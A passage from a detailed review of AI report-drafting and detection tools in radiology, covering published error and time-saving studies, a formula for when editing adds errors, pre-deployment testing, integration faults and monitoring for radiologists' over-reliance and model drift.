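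Other radiologists rated 800 of the signed reports, 400 from each period, without knowing which had started as drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or writing quality. This is evidence against a large decline, but the sample was too small to rule out a small one. If 5% of the reports written without drafts had contained a serious error, a simple comparison of the two groups would detect a rise to 7% only about one time in five.

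Huang and colleagues also counted the corrections that radiologists later added to signed reports, and found 16 before the tool and 17 with it. Corrections are a very rough measure of errors, because somebody has to notice a mistake before it can be corrected. Radiologists corrected about one report in 750, whereas Mosaic's panels found a significant error in about one in 15 of the original reports on abdominal, bone and joint X-rays.

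At the end of November 2026, Aidoc released figures for reports written with its drafting tool, First Read. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), subspecialist radiologists used a scale adapted from a standard peer-review system to review more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, without knowing which reports had involved the tool. On CT, they found discrepancies in 2.4% of reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. On chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

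The CT result amounts to 20 fewer discrepancies per 1,000 scans, which would be a large benefit if the drafts caused it. That depends on how cases came to be read with or without First Read. If radiologists used it more on simple scans, or if the most careful radiologists took it up first, reports drafted with it would look better even if the drafts had no effect. Blinding the reviewers does not fix either problem, but random allocation would. Aidoc's study is preliminary, and the company has listed errors, inconsistencies and automation bias as known risks of drafted reports.

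| Study | What the reviewers judged | Result with AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic Clinical Technologies, abdominal, bone and joint X-rays | Unedited drafts | 3.7% with a significant error | 6.5% |
| Mosaic Clinical Technologies, chest X-rays | Unedited drafts | 8.8% with any error | 17.0% |
| Aidoc, CT | Reports read with the draft | 2.4% with a discrepancy | 4.4% |
| Aidoc, chest X-rays | Reports read with the draft | 3.3% with a discrepancy | 4.8% |
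| Acosta and colleagues, chest CT | Signed reports | 0.27 significant errors per report | 0.38 |
| Huang and colleagues, X-rays | Signed reports | No significant difference in ratings | |

The figures for drafts and for finished reports come from different products and different patients, so we can't combine the rows to work out whether a radiologist's editing makes a good draft better.

Older studies add little evidence. Huang, Zhu and Ni searched for studies published up to 15 May 2026 and included 101. They judged none to be at low risk of bias, 15 at moderate risk, 72 at high risk and 14 at serious risk, the worst category. Only five were prospective or took place in real-world use. In 66 studies the software produced its text with no clinician involved, and a clinician worked with the draft while writing in only 15. None of the 68 technical studies dealt adequately with cases where the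 software produced no report or an unusable one. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every clinical outcome they examined.

### Where the saved time comes from

At Northwestern, the average X-ray took 159.8 seconds to report with a draft and 189.2 without, a saving of 15.5%. Colleagues without the tool showed no change over the same period, so a department-wide speed-up is unlikely to explain the saving. Mosaic Clinical Technologies reports larger gains from live use, with average efficiency rising by more than 27% on CT and by 31% on X-rays compared with the same radiologists' earlier work. These averages cover only radiologists who had read at least 50 drafted examinations, so they exclude anyone who disliked the drafts and stopped using them early.

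The amount radiologists rewrite is a poor guide to the time they save. *New AI Transforms Radiology With Speed, Accuracy Never Seen Before*, Northwestern's publicity on EIN Presswire, describes the drafts as "95 percent complete". In the study, the number of words that radiologists added, removed or replaced equaled 31% of the draft for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for a typical X-ray of another part of the body. Many of those changes may have been stylistic. Although radiologists rewrote the non-chest reports more heavily, the time saved did not differ significantly between chest and non-chest reports.

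AI drafts can also slow radiologists down. Huang, Zhu and Ni describe a study in which radiologists spent 18.3 seconds editing impressions written by AI and 12.2 seconds editing those written by radiologists, and changed about twice as many words in the AI ones. In a study of brain MRI, however, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 seconds to 53.

None of these figures separates time saved on dictation from time saved on reading the images. If AI drafts save a department much more time than its radiologists used to spend dictating, that is a reason to check whether the radiologists are also spending less time on other work, such as examining the images.

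### Drafts written for patients

Physicians also use AI to draft text for patients. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested AI-drafted reports that tell people with long-term illnesses how well they are following their treatment. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports on an editing screen that showed each section of text beside a chart of the data behind it, so they could compare a sentence about blood pressure with the readings without opening another window.

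The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content on average. They had one minor safety concern, which they corrected, and no serious ones. Yet their average rating for effort saved was 4.79 on a ten-point scale, where 5 stood for their usual way of writing. This was not significantly different from no saving. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox", in which physicians who are responsible for a text have to verify all of it, however accurate it is.

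The result is suggestive, but the time saving was rated, not measured, and one of the three physicians was clearly less happy with the drafts than the other two. Radiologists at Northwestern did save time, even though they are just as responsible for what they sign. Perhaps dictation makes up a larger share of a radiologist's work than writing does of the work on these patient reports. A more worrying possibility is that the physicians checked everything and some of the radiologists did not.

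Text for patients is also less likely to get a second check that could catch errors. A surgeon may ring the radiologist about a report that doesn't fit the patient's symptoms, but a patient may follow wrong advice without questioning it. Zhang and colleagues' software therefore has to state when data are missing instead of guessing. If a patient has skipped an essential measurement, such as a daily blood pressure check, a fixed rule marks the case as urgent regardless of the language model's assessment.

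### When editing makes reports worse

A radiologist who edits a draft can remove errors but can also add them, by deleting a real nodule as an invention, say, or typing "left" for "right". The share of signed reports with an error is therefore

signed error rate = *d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)*i*

where *d* is the share of drafts with an error, *c* the share of those that the editor catches and corrects, and *i* the share of correct drafts that the editor spoils.

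With Mosaic's figure of 3.7% for *d*, 37 of 1,000 drafts start with a significant error. If the editor catches half of these errors, 18.5 drafts still have one after editing. If the editor also introduces a significant error into 1% of the 963 correct drafts, that adds 9.6, for a total of about 28, compared with 37 if all the drafts were signed unread. If the editor introduces errors into 2% of the correct drafts, the total is about 38, and the patients would have been marginally better off without the check.

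Editing does net harm when *i* is greater than *dc*/(1 − *d*), which is 1.9% in this example. In the next table, the editor still catches half the errors and spoils 1% of the correct drafts, and only the quality of the drafts changes.

| Drafts with an error, per 1,000 | Errors the editor leaves | Errors the editor adds | Signed reports with an error | Editing does net harm if *i* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
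| 100 | 50.0 | 9.0 | 59.0 | 5.6% |
| 37 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 28.1 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 14.9 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 0.3% |

As the drafts improve, the editor has fewer errors to remove but just as many chances to add them. With 20 errors per 1,000 drafts, editing barely changes the number of errors, and with ten it raises the number by half. The real results could be worse than those in the table, because *c* may fall below 50%. The errors left in very good drafts are likely to be subtle, and an editor who meets one only every few days may stop expecting any.

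Nobody seems to have measured *c* and *i* for a drafting product in use. The Aachen experiment in the previous section gives some reason to think that *i* is not negligible. Readers' edits to AI-prefilled templates moved the reports further from the experts' opinion, although those readers were students and trainees. A hospital could measure the combined effect of *c* and *i* by having the same reviewers judge both the draft and the signed version of each case. Northwestern's system already stores both versions.

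It doesn't follow that radiologists should stop checking. Even an editor who makes good drafts slightly worse may leave patients better off than they were before AI. Mosaic's original reports had a 6.5% error rate, and with *d* at 3.7% and *c* at 50%, the editor would have to spoil 4.8% of the correct drafts to match that. The formula also counts all errors equally, so a check that catches a missed bleed but adds two harmless inaccuracies raises the error count, even though it is plainly worth having. An average can also hide some failures, such as when the software receives another patient's earlier scan.

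A department should therefore try to reduce *i* as well as increase *c*. Radiologists could leave correct sentences alone even when they would have worded them differently, since any rewording can introduce an error. When an edit adds or removes an important finding, the department could ask a second radiologist to check it before the report goes out. These edits should be a small share of the total, but they include both the most helpful and the most harmful ones.

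### Software that proofreads the text

A language model can catch some of the editor's slips by reading the finished report before sign-off. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek-R1 at a hospital in Guangzhou. The researchers planted 64 errors in 100 reports. The model found 60.9% of them when given instructions alone, and 84.4% when the instructions included six sample reports. Two trainees found about 52%, two mid-level radiologists 70%, and two senior radiologists 84% and 94%.

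The researchers then ran the model on 800 real emergency reports that nobody had yet verified. It flagged 207, and two senior radiologists confirmed an error in 117 of those, or 56.5%. The most common error was an omission (56 cases), such as a finding that the radiologist had described but left out of the impression. Only six were mix-ups of left and right. Most of the 90 false alarms raised minor points, such as suggesting that a trivial observation belonged in the impression, and 17 of the 90 might have improved the report anyway. The model based none of its alerts on content absent from the report.

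More than half the alerts were useful, a much higher yield than the roughly one in 150 from the software, described in an earlier section, that compares signed reports with the images. But the yield does not show how many errors the model missed. The model also took around 80 seconds per report, so a department would need to run it in the background or accept a wait before each signature.

The larger limitation is that the model reads only the text. It can notice that a liver lesion measures 1.2 cm in the findings and 1.2 mm in the impression, but it can't tell that the lesion doesn't exist if both sections describe it consistently. People wrote the reports in Shen and colleagues' study, and their mistakes included typing errors that an AI draft would seldom contain. In the formula's terms, a text proofreader should help much more with the errors that editors add than with the findings that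 a draft invents or misses.

Catching those requires some information from the image. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes Rad-Linter, a language model that compares the wording of a report with scores that another program calculated from the X-ray. It correctly sorted 98.5% of test pairs into consistent and inconsistent, compared with 80.5% for a set of fixed rules. The researchers generated the right answers automatically, so the result shows only that the model can detect whether a report matches the scores. The scores themselves could still be wrong about the patient. This kind of checker also needs scores from a program that is independent of the one that wrote the draft. Otherwise the two programs are likely to make the same mistakes, and the comparison will miss them.

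Cognita Imaging is testing whether several language models assess reports better together than one does alone, under an 18-month, $1.29 million contract with the FDA that began in June 2026. A "jury" of models will assess reports by people and by AI on about a million examinations. Radiologists will review the clinically important disagreements and decide whether the AI report, the jury or the original radiologist was wrong.

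## Testing the tool and its users before it goes live

The error rates in a vendor's studies come from other hospitals' patients and scanners. Before relying on those rates, a department can test the tool on its own work in four steps.

| Step | What it can reveal for the first time | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Define the use and the checker | Patients, scans or outputs outside the tool's authorisation | How accurate the tool is |
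| Run the tool on local past cases | Its errors on the department's own patients and scanners | Whether live results arrive on time and in the right place |
| Run it silently on live cases | Missing, late and misdirected results, and the number of alerts in a normal day | What clinicians do with the output |
| Release it to a small group | Changes in reading, reports and working time | Very rare faults, and habits that take years to form |

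The first step produces a short document stating which scans the tool will analyse, for which patients, who will check its output, and against what. This document is useful later, when other departments want to use the tool for patients it was not authorised for. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, advise hospitals to refuse such requests or treat them as new uses that need their own tests.

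The choice of patients also affects what share of a tool's flags are correct. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests running a pneumothorax tool only on inpatients, who have the condition more often. But the tool then never checks outpatients' X-rays, so radiologists must know that a missing flag on those X-rays doesn't mean the tool found no pneumothorax.

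### Past cases from the department's own archive

The setting can greatly affect a model's accuracy, as a result announced on 20 November by the American imaging chain SimonMed (2026) shows. The company took an investigational drafting model trained on more than 5 million chest X-rays and their reports, tuned it on more than 150,000 of its own outpatient examinations, and tested it on consecutive patients from 143 centres. Sensitivity for lung nodules rose from 62.6% to 80.8%. Before tuning, the model missed more than a third of the X-rays with nodules, despite its large training set.

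SimonMed says specificity fell modestly but gives no figure. If 5% of X-rays show a nodule, the tuned model finds about nine more nodules per 1,000 X-rays, but each percentage point of lost specificity adds nine or ten false positives. Some of the improvement on nodules, the largest for any finding, may come from the model reporting them more readily, which a lower threshold could have achieved without tuning.

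Most hospitals cannot retrain a commercial product, but they can measure how it performs before they switch it on. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends agreeing on measures of success beforehand and using test cases that vary in scanner, protocol and image quality. Brady and colleagues say that hospitals that can't manage a full test should at least compare their patients and equipment with those in the vendor's study. This comparison can show a children's hospital that a tool was tested only on adults, but it can't measure the tool's local error rate.

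The way a department collects its test cases can make the tool look more accurate than it is. Searching old reports for "pneumothorax" finds only those that a radiologist noticed, which are probably the easier ones. Radiologists miss some findings, so if the AI flags one that isn't in the old report, someone has to look at the image again to decide whether it is a false alarm or the radiologist missed it. The test set should also include difficult images. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends that teams run and document stress tests with severe metal artefact (streaks caused by implants) and unusual anatomy before the tool influences care.

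Draft reports need a different kind of scoring. Software can measure how closely a draft's wording matches the original report, but "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" differ by only one word and have opposite meanings. Scott Adams, a Canadian radiologist quoted by Anderson in the RSNA's 2025 *Daily Bulletin*, recommends measures of clinically significant error and review by radiologists.

### Silent running

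Silent running means operating the tool on live cases while hiding its output from clinicians. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that, unlike a test on old cases, this shows whether the inputs arrive reliably, how often some are missing, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the tool impractical. Hospitals can also use the period to choose thresholds, according to *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025).

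Brady and colleagues warn that scanners label images inconsistently and sometimes incompletely, so rules based on those labels may send the wrong part of a CT examination to the tool. Someone assembling a test set would probably correct such errors by hand without thinking of them as faults.

An NHS project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* first ran its AI tool without showing the output to radiologists or other clinicians, and the team reviewed the output afterwards. The results informed the tool's settings and its safety case, the document in which an NHS organisation explains why a system is safe to use. The team reviewed anonymised data, which protects privacy but can make it harder to call back a patient whose cancer the tool found and the radiologist missed. Before starting a test like this, a department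 should decide who will look at such disagreements and how soon, because a review after three months would be too late for someone with an untreated pneumothorax.

Silent running gives the department a baseline of reports written without the tool, to compare with those written after release. Because clinicians never see the output, it cannot show whether the output would mislead them. It also cannot show that a tool saves time, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out for laboratories. There is no standard method, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by the university's researchers found huge variation in how teams run silent trials and what they measure.

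### Faults in the connections

An accurate model can still cause harm if the software around it loses, delays or misplaces a result. The department can trigger most of these faults using invented patients in a test copy of its systems.

| Fault | Test | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The result goes to the wrong patient or an earlier scan | Send scans in quick succession for patients with similar names, including one with earlier scans, then switch rapidly between them | Every result shows the right patient, examination number and date |
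| The result arrives after sign-off | Delay the AI server and sign the report before it responds | The software alerts a named person to any important late finding |
| The tool fails and the screen looks normal | Turn the tool off, then send it an image that it cannot process | The screen says "not analysed" and gives a reason |
| Text goes into the wrong field | Send a different, recognisable value for each field, with left and right unequal | Each value appears in the right place in the report and the patient record |
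| The version changes without notice | Rerun a fixed set of cases regularly and compare the outputs and version numbers | Any difference triggers a new local test |

The wrong-patient faults described here occurred in image-viewing software, not AI tools. In September 2023, GE HealthCare warned hospitals that its Centricity PACS could hold images from two patients in a single study, according to the FDA. An AI tool that received such a study could analyse one patient's images and file a plausible result under the other's name. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge OrthoPACS* (2026) concerns a workstation that could display the previous patient's thumbnails after the user had opened the next patient's. In another recall, GE HealthCare told customers in May 2026 that they could keep using the affected software while awaiting a correction, the FDA reports. Users had to check the patient's name,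 number and date of birth, which made every reader responsible for catching the fault on every case.

A department that measures only the average delay can easily miss late results. A tool may return most results in five minutes but take an hour on Monday mornings, when the scanners are busiest. During silent running, the department should therefore record the share of results that arrive after sign-off, by hour and by scanner. If the worklist holds back each case until the AI has finished, as the Royal College of Radiologists proposes, the department should also check that an outage doesn't hold up urgent scans. The worklist could release a case after a time limit, with a notice that the AI has not run.

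Silent failure also distorts accuracy figures. If a tool with 90% sensitivity fails to run on 5% of scans, it flags only 85.5% of patients with the disease, assuming the failures are random. Sensitivity calculated only from completed analyses is still 90%. To detect the shortfall, the department has to compare the number of eligible scans with the number of results. Brady and colleagues recommend systematic analysis of unprocessed cases, and the American College of Radiology encourages manufacturers to show whether a result is pending, complete or rejected, and why.

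Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched authorised AI devices to FDA recalls and found that 60 of 950 devices accounted for 182 recall events, as summarised in the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, followed by delay or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so an early buyer may be the first to encounter a fault.

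The closest documented case to misplaced text is FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Change Healthcare Radiology Solutions Software* (2025), which concerns reports that might not display in full. Testers should therefore send a very long report as well as a typical one, and read it on the screen the referring doctor uses. If the last lines don't display, the impression may be missing.

Brady and colleagues cite a commercial AI tool for breast screening whose recall rate changed substantially after an update, so its users had to reset the decision threshold. Even an announced update can cause trouble, because a hospital can't learn from a notice that a new version is "improved" how many more women it will call back. The contract should require notice before each update, and the department should repeat its local test before accepting it.

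### Testing readers together with the tool

Brady and colleagues suggest estimating the benefit of a tool by adding the AI's correct detections to those of the radiologists. This sum is an upper limit, since it assumes that radiologists accept every correct flag and never miss an abnormality because the AI missed it. Experiments on automation bias show that radiologists do miss abnormalities for this reason.

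A better test has the department's own readers work with the tool's output. It can use errors the tool has already made on local past cases, which are more realistic than invented ones. Readers should include trainees and people who cover nights. They read each case with and without AI, several weeks apart, in random order. The set needs enough of the tool's misses and false alarms to score each type separately, and nobody should tell the readers how many there are.

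Such a set contains far more errors than a normal week, so its overall score is misleading. The department can instead put its own figures into the break-even calculation described earlier. Suppose readers gain 8 percentage points in sensitivity on the abnormalities the tool finds and lose 20 on those it misses. If the tool finds 80% of abnormalities, as the vendor's brochure might claim, the readers' overall sensitivity rises by 2.4 points. If it finds only 65%, as the department might measure, their sensitivity falls by 1.8 points. A similar calculation for healthy patients shows the effect on false alarms.

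For a drafting tool, the session can measure how many errors readers remove from flawed drafts and how many they add to correct ones, which are the two unknowns in the formula for edited reports. Acosta and colleagues planted errors in drafts, but a department could instead use mistakes the product made on the department's own scans. The readers will know they are being tested, which may make them more careful than they would be at the end of a long shift.

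The department should set its acceptance threshold before seeing any results, because a team that has paid for a tool and spent months connecting it will be tempted to call a disappointing figure good enough. The threshold should also allow for chance. If the tool finds 45 of 50 abnormalities, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. If it finds 180 of 200, the measured sensitivity is still 90%, but the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%. A department that needs a sensitivity of at least 85% could accept the second result but not the first.

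How easily readers notice an error matters as much as how often the tool makes one. Brady and colleagues recommend asking, for each kind of error, how likely staff are to notice it, how likely they are to correct it and what happens if they don't. Suppose one tool makes 20 errors per 1,000 cases and readers correct 90% of them, while another makes ten and readers correct half. A department that chose by accuracy alone would buy the second tool, even though it leaves five errors in the reports and the first leaves two.

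A tool could reasonably go live if it meets four conditions: the lower end of the confidence interval for its sensitivity meets the required level; readers with AI do no worse overall than readers alone; their performance drops by no more than an agreed amount on cases where the tool is wrong; and no test result reaches the wrong patient. The thresholds are a clinical judgement, and should be stricter for a brain bleed than for a bone spur.

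The results are also useful for training. Brady and colleagues recommend showing radiologists the tool's typical errors alongside "WOW cases", in which it found something impressive. The errors should get at least as much time, since showing only successes could encourage the trust that the reader test is meant to check.

### Release to a small group

The practice parameter allows some acceptance testing after a tool has gone live with a few users. These users are the first to act on the output, so the group should be small enough for one person to follow up every problem. Volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, so adding a sceptic, a trainee and someone who works nights gives a better idea of what will happen when everybody has the tool.

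A pilot can't prove that a tool is safe. Five radiologists who each read 50 X-rays a day produce 5,000 reports in 20 working days. If none of those reports goes to the wrong patient, the true rate of such mix-ups could still be as high as one in about 1,700. If 25 of the reports would normally contain a serious error, a rise to 30 could easily be chance. A rule that stops the pilot only when the drop in accuracy is statistically significant would therefore almost never stop it.

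Rules are more useful when they cover single events and changes that show up quickly. The department could switch the tool off after one result on the wrong patient, one undetected outage, or one serious error that reached a treating doctor. It could pause for review if too many results arrived late, if radiologists began accepting nearly everything, or if reading time fell by more than reduced dictation could explain. The American College of Radiology recommends deciding who has authority to take a tool offline, and considering specific stop rules for children, triggered for example by repeated misrouting of their scans or a sustained high rate of overrides. It also recommends preparing staff to work without AI during outages. A pilot group can practise this by turning the tool off for a morning.

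### What the guidance covers and what hospitals do

All the main guidance recommends local testing, but in varying detail. To be recognised under the American College of Radiology's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information*, a centre attests that it has a governance group, an inventory of its tools, documented rules for which scans each tool receives, and a process for local experts to assess performance on local data. The inventory should record the version, deployment date "and/or" instructions for use, so a site could apparently qualify without recording version numbers, which would make version changes hard to trace. The college's newer practice parameter lists the version among the key documents. The college issued it with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine in May 2026, and a formal accreditation programme may follow in spring 2027, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM: Quality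 management needed for successful use of imaging AI*.

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* offers broader guidance for whole hospitals, with seven elements ranging from governance to staff training. The Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, published it in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry coalition. The guidance advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will tune or validate it on a sample that resembles local patients. It also recommends checking tools that influence clinical decisions more closely than administrative ones, and having a channel for vendors to report model changes. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that in 2026 the coalition released detailed playbooks and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification,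 which covers the hospital's processes and does not validate individual products.

The five societies' statement, the two American College of Radiology documents and the 2025 hospital guidance set no minimum accuracy and do not require testing readers on cases where the tool is wrong. A hospital could follow all of them and still not know how often its radiologists would accept a false "normal" from the tool.

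There is little evidence on actual practice. Brady and colleagues cite a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly assess their AI's diagnostic accuracy, but it doesn't show how many had tested it once, before release. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many recommendations about ownership and reporting but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their tools. A certificate may therefore show that a hospital has a testing process without showing which tools went through it or how they scored.

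## Monitoring for over-reliance and falling accuracy

A tool that passed every test before release can lose accuracy when the hospital replaces a scanner, and the people who check its output can become less careful as they get used to it. Either change can make the other harder to detect. For example, if a tool begins to raise more false alarms and radiologists have begun to accept them, the radiologists will agree with the tool as often as before. A department seldom knows the right diagnosis when the tool is used, so most routine monitoring relies on signals that don't require it.

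### What the software can log

The PACS and the reporting system can record what the AI produced and what the clinician did next. These records do not measure accuracy, and each signal in them has both a harmless and a worrying explanation.

| Change in the log | Worrying explanation | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians override fewer outputs | They have stopped checking | They have learned when the tool is right |
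| Clinicians override more outputs | The tool has become less accurate | New staff are still getting used to it |
| Clinicians keep more of each draft | They sign without reading | The drafts now match the house style |
| Time from opening to sign-off falls | They spend less time on the images | They spend less time typing |
| Clinicians open the output less often | They ignore the tool | They have already seen the abnormality |
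| Alerts per day rise | The tool raises more false alarms | More patients have the disease |

The logs can mislead. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which runs 17 imaging tools of its own. For four of them, radiologists click to accept a result, send it for rework or reject it. One week, clicks on a tool that measures body composition rose sharply because a new user had been clicking on its results by mistake while looking for another tool's. Radiologists can also use a result without clicking anything, so the count understates use.

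### A hundred thousand scans for lung clots

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Chenhao Tan and Alexander Zentefis, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on how these signals behave in practice. It covers 117,063 CT scans of patients with suspected clots in the lung arteries, signed by 389 radiologists at eight sites of an American health system between 2012 and 2024. The sites switched on a commercial detection tool between August 2019 and July 2022. The AI's result was available for 53,880 scans, and the table breaks these down per 1,000.

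| | Radiologist reports a clot | Radiologist reports no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags a clot | 89 | 17 |
| AI flags nothing | 16 | 878 |

The average radiologist agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it did not. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. But about nine scans in ten show no clot, so a radiologist who ignored the AI would still agree with most of its negative results. In absolute numbers, radiologists disagreed with positive and negative results almost equally often.

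Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, and the rate then roughly levelled off. They continued to report clots in 2% to 3% of the scans the AI had not flagged.

Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half the flags and others almost none. Female radiologists accepted 88% of flags and male radiologists 82%, while experience made no clear difference. Some of this spread must be chance, because the median radiologist read only 5.4 of these scans a month, which would produce about seven flags a year. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting each flag, about 30% of those who saw seven would reject none, and about 9% would reject three or more. A department that ranked its radiologists on a year of such figures could easily question the wrong people.

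The quarter of radiologists who moved the pointer over the fewest flags (8%) and the quarter who moved it over the most (45%) both agreed with the AI's flags 81% of the time. Agreement was highest, at 91%, among those who moved it over about 26%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists bypass the tool while others examine its evidence and find reasons to reject it. If so, radiologists can have the same override rate for different reasons, and a department needs the viewing log to tell which applies.

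According to the logged times, radiologists signed reports 25.7 minutes sooner on average when they had looked at the AI's image, but the median saving was 1.4 minutes. A few reports left open for hours can produce a gap like that, so medians are safer for monitoring.

The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis hardly changed, from 3.6 hours before the tool to 3.7 after. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also describe mortality as roughly unchanged. That is true at one year (11.7% before and 11.8% after), but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, more than chance would readily explain. These figures aren't adjusted for how ill the patients were. The share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, and the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the tool caused deaths, but it isn't evidence of safety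 either.

### Learning or over-reliance

The fall in rejected flags from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned which flags to trust, or that they stopped questioning them. Suppose, for illustration, that 88 of every 100 flags mark a real clot and 12 are false. Radiologists who rejected only the false flags would have a 12% override rate, but so would radiologists who accepted most flags without question and rejected 12 that marked real clots.

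| | Flags rejected | False flags rejected | Real clots rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 | 11 of 12 | 19 of 88 |
| Second year, after learning | 12 | 11 of 12 | 1 of 88 |
| Second year, with over-reliance | 12 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 88 |

After learning, radiologists still catch nearly all the false flags. If they over-rely on the AI, they accept eight, and as many patients may take blood thinners they don't need. But over-reliance also benefits some patients, because fewer real clots go unreported than in the first year.

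The tool's flags may also have become more accurate. If radiologists accepted 18 more of every 100 flags and nothing else changed, the share of all scans reported as showing a clot should have risen by about two percentage points. That share was 10.1% before the tool and 10.3% after, with no visible change during the rollout. However, monthly figures ranged from 7% to 14%, so a small rise could have gone unnoticed. Sites also joined at different times, which changed the mix of readers and patients in each year's average.

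To separate these explanations, a hospital needs the correct diagnosis for a sample of accepted and rejected flags from each year. Repeat scans are a poor substitute, partly because only 1,375 of 35,896 patients had one within 30 days. The published percentages imply that the radiologist had rejected a flag on the first scan for 26 of them. In eight of those 26, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the second scan, but it could have been there all along or formed between scans. Clots can also clear with treatment. When the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36% of repeat scans.

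A record of the clinician's first decision, which Pesapane and colleagues recommend, would be more useful. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of ultrasound tools, advises checking such records for changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. The lung-clot logs contain no first decision, because radiologists could see the AI's result while reading. A department that normally shows output from the start could collect first decisions on a random sample of cases.

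The same ambiguity arose in a smaller study, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), in which Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues tested a monitoring platform on old chest X-rays at two NHS trusts. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected AI results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at one trust. At the other it rose from about 70% to just over 80%, according to the researchers' statistical model, although one of the four readers there came to agree with the AI less. The readers whose agreement rose were junior doctors who fitted the sessions around clinical and on-call work, while those at the first trust were experienced radiographers with time set aside. Over-reliance under pressure would explain the increase, but the researchers had no correct diagnoses to test this against.

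### Faster signing and fewer corrections

Mosaic Clinical Technologies says it continuously tracks how often radiologists keep or change the findings in its AI drafts, and how long they take to sign, to identify and correct over-reliance. It calls the early monitoring results encouraging, but its announcement of the programme gives no thresholds, rates or examples of radiologists whose habits it had to correct. Because the company also promotes the drafts as a way to report faster, someone has to decide in advance how large a fall in signing time would suggest over-reliance.

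Chupetlovska, Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, propose watching two signals together. Their subject is segmentation, in which software outlines an organ or tumour and a radiologist corrects the outline. The Dice coefficient measures how closely two outlines match:

Dice = 2 × (area in both outlines) / (area of the first + area of the second)

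The overlap score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. If the score for the same AI model rises over time while radiologists spend less time on corrections, the researchers warn that automation bias could be contributing. The comparison must use the same model because an improved version would produce the same pattern.

For a drafting tool, the equivalent warning would be that radiologists keep more of the drafted findings and sign sooner, even though the software version hasn't changed. Nobody seems to have tested this for reports. Radiologists' growing experience with the software could also explain the pattern, so it justifies reviewing some cases but doesn't prove there is a problem. The measure should count changes to findings and ignore rewording.

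### Changes in the images and in the output

Drift, a change in a tool's accuracy over time, often starts with a change in the images. Software can compare new images with earlier ones without knowing any patient's diagnosis. The simplest checks use the labels attached to each scan. At the Mayo Clinic, an alert goes out when a new scanner model appears. Cook and colleagues also chart how often each tool runs, and saw one tool's weekly count drop to zero after staff renamed an MRI series, which stopped the scans from reaching it.

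Luis and colleagues examined the images themselves. Their software reduced each X-ray to a set of numbers describing its appearance, then measured how far it lay from the average. It marked 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or artefacts. The researchers had set the threshold so that nearly a tenth of the X-rays would exceed it, so the count means little by itself, but a later rise in the share marked as unusual would be a warning.

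They also monitored how often two commercial tools reported each abnormality, after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The method adds up small departures from the expected rate and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. They tuned it to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result. It raised four alarms, including one for too many masses in the centre of the chest and one for too few calcified aortas. Each chart tracked either increases or decreases in one abnormality and had a 5% chance of a false alarm. A hospital that watches ten abnormalities for both increases and decreases has 20 charts and should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed.

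The rate at which a tool flags cases can also change because more or fewer patients have the disease, as when flu season brings more pneumonia. And a tool can become less accurate while its rate stays the same, for example if it misses five more cases and raises five more false alarms.

These results cover only one of the two trusts because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted the second trust's. A department investigating a slow decline will need records from long before anyone noticed it.

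### Comparing the output with signed reports

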